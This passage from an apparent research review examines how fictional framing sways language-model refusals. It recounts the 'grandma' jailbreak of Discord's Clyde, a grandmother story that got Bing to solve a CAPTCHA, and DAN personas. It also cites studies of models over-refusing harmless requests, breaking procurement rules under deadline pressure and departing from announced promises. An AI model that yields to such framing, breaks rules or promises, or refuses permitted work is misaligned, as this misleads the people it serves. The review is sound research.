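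Qin and colleagues used their diagnosis to build a defence called MD-Shield. They collected cases in which a model had complied, then used GPT-4 to rewrite them. In each rewrite, the character feels tempted to comply, checks whether the request could do real harm, rejects staying in character as an excuse and then refuses in its own voice. A thief might refuse out of professional pride. A character asked for a defamatory letter might propose a lawful confrontation based on evidence. If the request is harmless outside the story, such as a request for a magic spell, the character complies.

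Qin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 180 of these examples, mixed with ordinary role-play. On cases the model had not seen, harmful answers fell from 25.8% to 8.6%, and it stayed in character as well as before. With entirely new characters, the rate fell from 7.8% to 4.4%. A rival method trained on about 15,000 examples had lower rates on both tests, 5.0% and 3.3%, and stayed in character almost as well. MD-Shield, Qin and colleagues' method, had a clearer advantage on a separate role-play test, where it gave harmful answers 2.3% of the time and scored 0.91 out of 1 for staying in character. Another safety-trained model gave harmful answers at a similar rate, 2.7%, but scored only 0.43 for staying in character because it tended to give generic refusals.

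The characters could refuse without leaving the story, which is useful for the pretraining account. A villain who declines out of pride is as believable as one who agrees, so a scene usually has more than one plausible continuation, and a small amount of later training can change which one the model writes.

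## Case reports, everyday use of fiction and developers' rules

Users were reporting that a story could get round a chatbot's refusals before researchers ran most of the experiments described so far. The best-known report concerns the "grandmother" prompt of April 2023. The OECD's *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions via 'Grandma Exploit'* (2023), an entry in an incident database, records that users obtained dangerous instructions with this prompt from Clyde, an OpenAI-powered chatbot on the messaging service Discord. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is better evidence for the date than for the details. The video games site Kotaku described an example posted on the social network Mastodon, in which a user asked Clyde to play their late grandmother and Clyde answered in that role.

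### What one transcript can show

Kotaku concluded that asking a bot to pretend to be someone else seemed to be enough. The transcript can't establish this or any other cause, because the prompt changed several things at once. It gave the model a character, presented the user as bereaved, recalled an affectionate habit and made the request part of the scene. Four elements that can each be present or absent make 16 possible prompts, and the transcript shows one reply to one of them. The reply may not even have had a single cause, since Chowdhury, Chang and Li found that the parts of a fiction can have a far stronger effect together than separately.

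People also tend to share the attempts that succeed. Suppose a chatbot grants a certain request 5% of the time, whatever story comes with it. If 20 people each try a different story, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and with 100 people it is over 99%. A transcript of that success would make the story look effective even though it had no effect.

A later case at least includes a refusal for comparison. Fanatical Futurist (2023), a technology blog, reports that a user named Denis Shiryaev asked Bing's chatbot to read a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The chatbot declined at first, but solved the puzzle after Shiryaev added a story about a dead grandmother. The earlier refusal makes it more likely that something he changed made the difference. But Shiryaev described the method as "prompt-visual engineering", so he may have changed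 the picture as well as the words. The story could also have worked by disguising the puzzle as something else, rather than through sympathy for a bereaved user.

There seems to be no reliable public record of how later updates affected the grandmother prompt. More is known about DAN, another early role-play prompt, which gave ChatGPT a persona that was supposed to ignore ChatGPT's rules. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, some users found within days that DAN had stopped working, even when they reminded the model to stay in character. They suspected that OpenAI had intervened, but the company generally didn't discuss how it handled particular loopholes.

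Without that information, a prompt's failure is as hard to interpret as its success. OpenAI might have trained the model to handle such stories better, or it might only have blocked wording close to the original. Trying the grandmother prompt on a current model wouldn't show which is true, because descriptions of it have been online since 2023 and newer models have probably learned from their training text that it is a well-known trick.

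### How much fiction people ask for

Many people use chatbots for fiction simply because they want the story. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) estimated how many by studying WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. The Allen Institute for AI collected the part they used from April 2023 to May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published.

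The researchers showed a language model the first three exchanges of each conversation and asked whether the user had requested fiction. They defined fiction broadly, to include role-play and "what if" questions about existing characters. To check the method, they labeled 300 conversations themselves. By their labels, 97% of the conversations the model marked as fiction were fiction, and the model found 94% of the fiction in the sample.

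Of 573,453 conversations in English, 195,271 involved fiction, or 34%. About half of these were fan fiction, and over a quarter were sexually explicit.

Just 2% of the fiction users accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34% to 7.1%. The higher figure is the better measure of how much fiction a model receives, while the lower one is closer to what a typical user wants.

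Neither figure applies directly to today's products. WildChat's users needed no account and had looser limits than ordinary ChatGPT users, which may have attracted people who wanted to test the model's boundaries. The models are also long out of date. Gupta and colleagues note that the share they found is higher than an earlier estimate for Claude.

The conversations also show how much ordinary users rely on storytelling conventions. They often asked for familiar material such as time travel, vampires and happy endings, and their opening messages were long, with a median of 103 words. The most prolific user began nearly the same scene thousands of times. In one version, a character has a medical emergency, a friend asks whether anyone has a phone, and the text breaks off mid-sentence. GPT-3.5 finished the sentence, had another friend find a phone and call an ambulance, and ended the scene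 happily.

This is how a model should behave if it has learned how such scenes usually go, since a phone that someone needs in a crisis tends to turn up in time. But GPT-3.5 had no reason to refuse to continue this story, so the exchange is an example of a convention steering a plot and leaves open whether a convention can overcome a refusal.

### Why most alarms about fiction would be false

WildChat automatically labels a conversation as toxic if either of two programs flagged any message in it. The label appears on 17% of all conversations, 35% of those involving fiction, and about 7% of the rest (27,126 of 378,182). Conversations involving fiction were therefore nearly five times as likely to carry the label as others. This ratio doesn't measure how dangerous fiction writers are, because a sex scene or a murderer's threats could trigger the label without anyone seeking help with a crime.

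A hypothetical example shows how hard it would be to find real misuse among all this fiction. Suppose one in every 1,000 fiction conversations is an attempt to get help that the model should refuse, which would make 195 attempts in WildChat. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of these attempts and wrongly flags only 1% of the other conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
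| Real attempts | 176 | 19 | 195 |
| Innocent fiction | 1,951 | 193,125 | 195,076 |
| All fiction | 2,127 | 193,144 | 195,271 |

Although the detector is right about 99% of the innocent conversations, only 176 of its 2,127 alarms are correct, or about one in twelve. The innocent conversations outnumber the attempts so heavily that 1% of them is still a large number. The general formula is:

Share of alarms that are correct = b · s / (b · s + (1 − b) · f)

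Here b is the share of all conversations that are real attempts, s is the share of attempts the detector catches, and f is the share of innocent conversations it wrongly flags. For half of the alarms to be correct in this example, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%, or one innocent conversation in 1,100. If attempts were ten times as common, nearly half of the alarms would be correct with the same detector. The toxicity label would do far worse, since even if it caught all 195 attempts, only about one in 350 of the fiction conversations it marks would be a real attempt.

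The false alarms would also fall mostly on a few people. One WildChat user had more than 900 conversations over eleven months and could expect about nine false alarms at a 1% error rate. These would probably come in clusters, because a detector that wrongly flags a storyline once is likely to flag it again, and 85% of the conversations among the ten most prolific users opened with a repeat or near-repeat of an earlier prompt.

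The harm this does depends on what follows an alarm. A brief question about what the user needs delays a writer by only a few seconds, but a refusal can end the story, and a ban can end months of work.

### When the distress behind a story is real

In a jailbreak like the grandmother prompt, the user invents distress to get an answer. But a user who is really in distress can also express it through a character, and the model can treat it as part of the fiction.

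Telos, an independent research group, states in its post *The Oldest Failure Mode in Chatbot Safety Still Isn't Fixed* that lawsuits filed in 2024 and 2025 cite fictional framing as a mechanism in cases about the deaths of vulnerable users, but it doesn't name the cases. Claims in a complaint are allegations that a court has yet to test against the company's evidence. Even a ruling against a company might not establish what the fiction contributed, because the conversations may also differ from ordinary ones in other ways, such as their length or the user's attachment to the character.

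In May 2026, Telos also tested twelve models in the same kind of five-turn role-play, ten times each, with the user's messages giving growing signs that the trouble was real. Four models reliably dropped the role, five stayed in it, and three varied between runs. The test is useful as a lead but too limited to rank models by. Telos has promised to describe the method fully in a later paper.

Ten runs are too few to show that a model is reliable. A model that failed 26% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all ten. Telos warns that a perfect score means only that none of the failures it tested for appeared.

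The published account also mentions no comparison without role-play, so the test can't show that the fiction made the models slower to respond to distress. The same models might have missed the same signs in a plain conversation. A fair test would include conversations with and without role-play, each with and without signs of real distress. Comparing the conversations that contain signs of distress would show whether the fiction delays a response. Role-play without real distress would show how often a model interrupts a sad but harmless story. Without that condition, a model could score well by dropping its role whenever a character suffers, which would make it of little use for writing most novels.

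### What the developers' documents ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* handles conflicts like these by ranking instructions. The October 2025 version puts OpenAI's firmest rules first, followed by system messages, instructions from developers who build on the model, instructions from users, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules from two kinds of default. The last column of the table applies these distinctions to stories.

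| Kind of rule | Example | Can a story change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | No help with causing people direct physical harm | No |
| User-level default | Truthfulness and objectivity | Only if the user explicitly asks for something else |
| Guideline | Avoiding swearing | Yes, by implication |

In OpenAI's example for the last row, a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, which implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. For hard rules, the 2025 version instructs the model not to let messages with less authority affect how it interprets them, and to resist moral appeals, among other things. Under these rules, a dying wish could make a model gentler or less formal but could not weaken a hard rule.

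In the *Model Spec*, OpenAI also acknowledges that a model sees only the current interaction and rarely has full information about a user's situation or intent. The section "Assume best intentions" gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan without first demanding an ethical justification. By the same standard, a user who wants a poem about a lighthouse shouldn't have to supply a sympathetic story, such as one about a dying grandmother, to get it.

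OpenAI has revised the Model Spec twice since then in ways that bear on stories. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and which kinds of relational interaction with a model are appropriate for teenagers. In October, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should help a model understand what people intend.

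Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the most serious prohibitions unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same. So OpenAI now gives models more guidance on using a person's circumstances, but those circumstances still cannot override the hard rules. Mowshowitz also quotes a rule that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even in a task described as a simulation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. The rule matters most for models that act, for example by sending emails, and limits how far a fictional setting can excuse what they do.

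Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and therefore don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, such as a borderline request from a grieving user.

Anthropic puts more emphasis on character than OpenAI does. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that it plays a crucial role in training, and Anthropic has also trained models on stories about an AI that lives up to it. OpenAI writes the *Model Spec* mainly for human readers and presents it as a description of the behaviour it wants, separate from the methods that produce it. Mowshowitz contrasts the rules of action in the *Model Spec* with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz also discusses how the constitution handles claims of authority and the risk of suicide.

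The two approaches are most likely to differ when a story involves a situation that no rule covers. A model that follows a ranking of instructions must determine which instruction applies and how much authority that instruction has, while a model trained towards a character must judge what someone with that character would do for a grieving user. The second approach probably gives the story more influence, which helps if the user is sincere but may not if the user is lying.

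Neither document is evidence of how finished models behave. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, partly because training can never cover every situation. It also says it usually writes the document up to three months ahead of its models' behavior. It has released tests that measure how well its models follow the document.

### Judging a request with and without its story

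In many requests for fiction, the story is what the user is asking for. This limits one defense a developer could try against attackers who use stories, which is to have the model ignore the story and judge only the request. One WildChat user wrote 182 words about a news editor who buys a scarf, travels back to 1994 and prevents her parents' forced marriage. Without those details, there would have been nothing to answer, and GPT-3.5 used almost all of them in its 679-word story.

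If a model ignored the story in a crime novelist's request, it might be left with only a question about a crime, which it would refuse. Ignoring the story also discards honest information, such as the hospital stay that explains why someone needs a letter written in another person's name.

A simple calculation shows when a story should make a difference. Let p be the share of people sending a certain prompt who would misuse the answer. H is the harm that each of them would do with it, beyond what they could have done anyway, and B is the benefit to each of the other users. Refusing everyone is better than helping everyone if:

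p · H > (1 − p) · B

If one user in 100 would misuse the answer, refusing is better when the harm from one misuse is more than 99 times the benefit to one legitimate user. If a story makes it credible that only one in 1,000 would misuse it, the harm has to be more than 999 times the benefit. Between those two limits, the story is a good reason to help instead of refusing. Below both limits the model should help with or without a story, and above both it should refuse even a sincere novelist. This gives some support to OpenAI's division between hard rules and defaults that can change with context.

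Stories are easy to type, so once people learn that one works, those who intend misuse will copy it, and p will rise again among the people who tell it. A story about a dead grandmother may have been reasonable evidence of sincerity before April 2023, but it is much weaker evidence now.

Judging a request by what the answer would contain avoids part of this problem, because usable instructions stay usable inside a copied story. A scene about a safecracker can be tense without explaining how to open a real safe. Leaving out such instructions makes the fiction somewhat less technically realistic, but it withholds most of what attackers want.

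The standard is hard to apply consistently, though, and a cautious model or filter will block a lot of harmless work. When researchers edited the internals of two small models to restore their refusals, the models also refused many more harmless requests. Stopping every WildChat conversation labeled toxic would have cut off 67,744 of the 195,271 conversations involving fiction.

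## Dying wishes, promises and heroic necessity: the evidence for each

To decide how much weight a model should give a user's story, a developer would need to know which kinds of story sway models and by how much. No published experiment seems to have measured this for dying wishes, promises or heroes who break a rule to save a life. But each of these conventions adds other elements to a prompt, such as grief or a deadline, and researchers have tested several of those elements separately.

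### Dying wishes

Readers expect characters to carry out a dying wish or regret failing to. A dying-wish scene also includes grief, time pressure and a sympathetic person who wants something. The grandmother prompt of 2023 had a bereaved user but no last request, so even this famous case does not test the convention.

The best-controlled evidence on sympathy comes from decisions with fixed rules. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) gave eight models cases from health care, finance and education. In one, a homeowner with a credit score of 672 wants to refinance a mortgage, but the rule requires 680, so the correct answer is no. Some prompts added a vivid account of the applicant's hardship and danger. Others added neutral text of about the same length (within 10%) on an unrelated subject, such as a botanical garden.

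The hardship story made almost no difference, with an effect size (Cohen's h) of 0.003. At a 50% approval rate, that is a change of about 0.15 percentage points. The human studies that Chun and Elkins cite for comparison found effects of 0.3 to 0.8, and 0.3 would be about 15 points. The models usually changed their decision when the relevant facts changed, and seven of the eight complied with a direct order to approve, so they weren't simply rigid. The prompts included an instruction to disregard the stories, but the effect stayed negligible when the researchers removed it.

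However, the answer there follows from a credit rule, and no comparable rule determines whether a model should write a poem. Sympathy seems to have more influence on open questions. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models read neutrally worded cases, such as a patient facing a $225 bill for home oxygen, and judged whether public assistance should increase, decrease or stay the same. Many models favoured more assistance after the researchers induced sadness unrelated to the case. The grief version of the lighthouse request could work the same way.

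Emotional language can also make models less helpful. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) put a first-person emotional statement before otherwise unchanged requests from public safety test sets. Llama 3.1 8B refused 17.2% of the harmless requests without the statement and 21.4% with it. Qwen3-8B also refused more harmless requests, but refusals of harmful requests showed no consistent change. In one example, the model reassured the user but never did the task. A model could similarly offer a grieving grandchild condolences but not the poem they asked for. The experiment did not include a neutral statement of equal length, so part of the increase may come from the added text rather than its emotional content.

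Sadab and colleagues also analysed the messages in the donation games, where appeals for one person raised no more than appeals for a group. After they controlled for which two models were playing, urgency and gratitude helped predict how much money was transferred, but a focus on an individual did not. These are only correlations, and gratitude may partly result from the transfers, since a model that has received money has more reason to say thank you.

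A deadline had a far larger effect in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), which tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation required certified suppliers for large purchases, and they cost nearly twice as much as the others. With a neutrally worded rule and a small, unlikely fine, GPT-OSS-120B chose a certified supplier 96% of the time. When an employee pleaded a deadline, the figure fell to 9%, and no other model exceeded that.

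The result is less uniform than it sounds, because Gemma 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast chose certified suppliers only 0% and 8% of the time even without the deadline. The certified suppliers also needed at least a week to deliver, while the others needed two or three days, so the deadline was a practical reason to break the rule, whether or not the models responded to the sense of crisis. A dying wish also comes with a time limit, since a poem that arrives next month is no use to someone with days to live. If a control removes the time limit along with the wish, researchers will attribute the deadline's effect to the wish.

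### Promises

In fiction, characters who make great sacrifices to keep a promise are admirable, and those who break one usually suffer for it. A promise in a prompt also introduces a relationship with someone whom a refusal would let down.

Research on commitment in language models, including the persuasion experiment and the door-in-the-face tests by Jordan, is mostly about the model's own earlier answers, not vows made by characters in a story.

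Okamoto and colleagues also found that a model's earlier answers affected its later ones. In some conversations, the purchasing assistant first chose a certified supplier and then received a manager's order to switch. DeepSeek V3.2 kept its choice 25% of the time after an ordinary first exchange, but 95% of the time if it had already resisted a claim that a manager had given permission. The researchers attribute this to commitment. Selection could also explain it, because the 95% figure leaves out conversations in which the model gave in to the first round of pressure.

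Models can also make promises of their own. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models publicly announce a move in simple games and then choose in private. The models departed from their announcements in about 56.6% of scenarios, and most models did so without mentioning that they were breaking a promise. Some departures helped the other players. The rate doesn't show that promises have no effect on what models choose, because showing that would require a comparison with models that faced the same choice without announcing a move.

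The closest evidence on promises inside a story comes from Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. They gave 22 models short moral dilemmas with two possible actions, one of which broke a moral rule. They then kept the actions the same but changed the description by spelling out the good that breaking the rule would do, describing the suffering it would relieve, or making the person in need a relative or friend. Each model answered each version 60 times, with the wording of the question and the order of the actions varied.

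When the rule was to keep a promise, spelling out the good consequences of breaking it made models 12.7 percentage points more likely to do so. Only two of the nine other rules, those about suffering and close relationships, showed larger increases, at about 13 points each. The promise figure is an average over only 12 dilemmas, and the other two are based on three dilemmas each.

So models seem to weigh a promise against other reasons, and they will give it up for a good enough one. How much weight they give it is unknown, because no dilemma had a matched control in which the character faced the same choice without having made a promise.

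### Heroic necessity

In stories of heroic necessity, the hero breaks a rule to save a life and usually turns out to have been right. These stories combine very high stakes, a lack of alternatives and a moral reason that could persuade a model on its own.

In the Heinz dilemma, a classic from psychology, a man steals a drug to save his dying wife. When pressed for an answer, all eight models in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) judged the theft justified. Textbooks have discussed the dilemma for decades, so the models may have learned the usual verdict from their training data.

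Sauter and Schirmer chose less familiar dilemmas to avoid this problem. In one, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the rate of choosing the rule-breaking action. The last column comes from a survey of 132 people on 20 dilemmas, which covered these two rules and two others.

| What the researchers changed | Models: killing | Models: breaking the law | People: all 20 dilemmas |
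|---|---|---|---|
| Good consequences spelled out | 10.1 | 10.5 | 8.3 |
| Suffering described vividly | 4.7 | 7.3 | 10.5 |
| Relative or friend in need | 4.1 | 4.5 | 12.2 |

The large effect of consequences favours the explanation that models respond to reasons. In the hostage dilemma, the added text also introduces a new benefit, that the killing could prevent further crimes, which strengthens the case for it. The descriptions of consequences and suffering were on average 10 to 12 words longer than the originals, and Sauter and Schirmer did not test neutral text of the same length. The change of relationship adds hardly any words, which makes it the cleanest comparison of the three, and it had the smallest effect on models in both columns.

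People responded most to relationships and least to consequences, the opposite of the models' order. If models had simply absorbed human reactions, the two orders should have been similar. But the human estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 4 to 13 points for consequences and 5 to 19 for relationships, so people's true order could be different. All three changes also favoured breaking the rule, and the test included no story that favoured keeping it.

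A model may agree that a rule should give way and still refuse to help break it. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models for help with breaking rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or allowed a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of 14,650 such requests, even though none raised a separate safety concern. In 57.5% of cases, they engaged with the reason that undermined the rule. If both percentages cover the same replies, at least 32.9% engaged with that reason and still refused.

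This counts strongly against the idea that a noble cause gets models to help, because the cause here really was good. However, *Moral Combat* (Khorramrouz, Wang and Levy, 2026) reports that models often comply with harmful requests they had refused once those requests appear morally justified.

*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) found that giving improper requests a better motive had little measurable effect on refusals. The researchers changed the user's stated goal from misleading people to improving a document, and kept the other features that affected refusal. Across eight models, refusals fell from 44.2% to 41%. The test used only 13 edited requests, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 9.6 points to a rise of 5.8, so a moderate effect remains possible. The largest change came from asking whether an action was acceptable instead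 of asking the model to do it, but that edit changes the request itself.

Higher stakes don't have a consistent effect either. Okamoto and colleagues replaced routine purchases, such as toner, with safety equipment, such as fire extinguishers and hard hats. The rate at which models chose certified suppliers changed by no more than 8 percentage points in almost every comparison, rising in some and falling in others. But each figure came from at most 25 conversations and had a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The stakes were also of a different kind, because buying uncertified safety equipment doesn't save anyone.

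*ContextAdapt* (2026) compared high-stakes and low-stakes versions of professional scenarios in 144 combinations of model, field and value. Raising the stakes changed how appropriately the models behaved by more than 20 points in 43 combinations, for the better in 38 and for the worse in five. A heroic emergency might therefore make a model more careful rather than more willing, depending on what the situation puts at risk.

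### An experiment that isolates the convention

These studies suggest that a direct test could again use pairs of harmless, conflicting instructions. For example, a model could receive one instruction to write the lighthouse poem in rhyme and another to write it without, along with a story that favours the rhymed version.

The story should come just before the second instruction. In preliminary tests by Geng and colleagues, results varied about nine times as much between phrases placed there as between phrases placed before the first instruction, where models mostly tried to satisfy both instructions. Researchers should also swap the instructions so that the story favours the unrhymed poem half the time.

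Each convention needs a control story that matches it in length, emotion and stakes:

| Convention | Story with the convention | Control story |
|---|---|---|
| Dying wish | A dying grandmother asks for rhymes as her last wish | Her sister is dying in the next room, and the grandmother asks for rhymes just as earnestly and needs the poem just as soon |
| Promise | The grandson has promised her rhymes | He has decided on rhymes and she is counting on them, but he has promised nothing |
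| Heroic necessity | An adventure in which a lighthouse keeper must break a ban on rhymed signals to save a ship | An accident report with the same ban, ship and danger |

Readers who don't know the purpose of the test should rate both stories in each pair for sadness, urgency, stakes and how badly somebody wants the rhymes, since that desire alone could sway a model. The researchers can then discard any pair whose ratings differ. The heroic pair is the hardest to match because an accident report also differs from an adventure in style.

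Every story should appear in three versions, with the model as a character in the first, the author in the second, and an assistant whose user describes the same events as real in the third. With two kinds of story, this gives six conditions for each convention.

The same stories should then go to a base model, which has only been through pretraining, and to its post-trained version. Asking both for a poem won't work well. When Chun and Elkins tried their task on a base model, it failed to keep to its assigned role in 68.3% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the post-trained models. Instead, researchers can write a rhymed poem (R) and an unrhymed one (U) themselves and calculate how probable each model finds them after the convention story (S) and after the control (C):

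Shift = [log P(R | S) − log P(U | S)] − [log P(R | C) − log P(U | C)]

A positive shift means the convention makes the rhymed poem more likely than the control story does. Subtracting the control removes any general preference for one of the poems. If R is twice as probable as U after the convention story and equally probable after the control, the shift is log 2, or about 0.69. Because the model writes nothing, its skill at following instructions matters much less. For this part of the test, the story should end where the character's poem would begin, so the base model has a natural text to continue.

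The pattern across models and positions then points to an explanation:

| Base model | Post-trained, as a character | Post-trained, as an assistant | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | Shift | Little or none | Pretraining taught the convention, and it works through the character |
| Shift | Shift | Equal shift | Pretraining taught the convention, and it also reaches the assistant |
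| Shift | None | None | Pretraining taught the convention, and post-training suppresses it |
| None | None | Shift | Post-training taught the assistant to honour such requests |
| None | None | None | Emotion, stakes or length explain any gain over a plain request |

The author's version, in which the model writes the whole scene, helps to interpret the first row. If the shift is just as large there, the convention probably steers the plot in general, even when the model doesn't take on one character's voice. The last row also needs a plain request for comparison.

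The difference between positions may be small. In *ContextAdapt*, it mattered little whether the model made a decision itself or advised someone else. That comparison involved no fiction, but it is a reason to run enough conversations to detect a small difference.

### How many conversations the test needs

Suppose a model follows the favoured instruction 20% of the time after the control story and 25% of the time after the story with the convention. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent conversations needed in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is:

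n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.20 and p₂ is 0.25. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The result is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,090 conversations.

Conversations that use the same story and pair of instructions (the same item) are not independent, because some items favour one answer whatever the convention. Geng and colleagues saw how much wording can matter, with their ten most effective phrases scoring 74% to 85% and their ten least effective scoring under 11%. If m is the number of conversations per item and ρ is the correlation between conversations within an item, the required number grows by a factor of:

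1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 50 conversations per item and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 5.9, which raises the total to about 6,400 per condition. Using more items and repeating each one less often is much more efficient:

| Conversations per item | Factor | Conversations per condition | Items per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1,090 | 1,090 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1,530 | 305 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 2,070 | 207 |
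| 50 | 5.9 | 6,430 | 129 |

With this correlation, the test needs at least 109 items per condition (0.1 × 1,090), however many times the researchers run each one. A study with 20 deathbed scenes would be much too small, even if the scenes were carefully written.

These figures assume that each condition uses different items. If both conditions use the same instructions and matched stories, much of the variation between items cancels out, so fewer conversations are needed. The size of the reduction depends on how much the convention's effect varies from item to item, which a pilot study could estimate.

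Comparing a convention's effect across positions takes more data. If the convention raises the rate from 20% to 25% when the model plays a character and has no effect when it is the assistant, a test needs about 2,100 independent conversations in each of the four conditions to detect the difference. With 50 conversations per item, it needs about 12,400 per condition, or nearly 50,000 for one convention and one model. The persuasion experiment was more than twice as large, so a test of this size is feasible.
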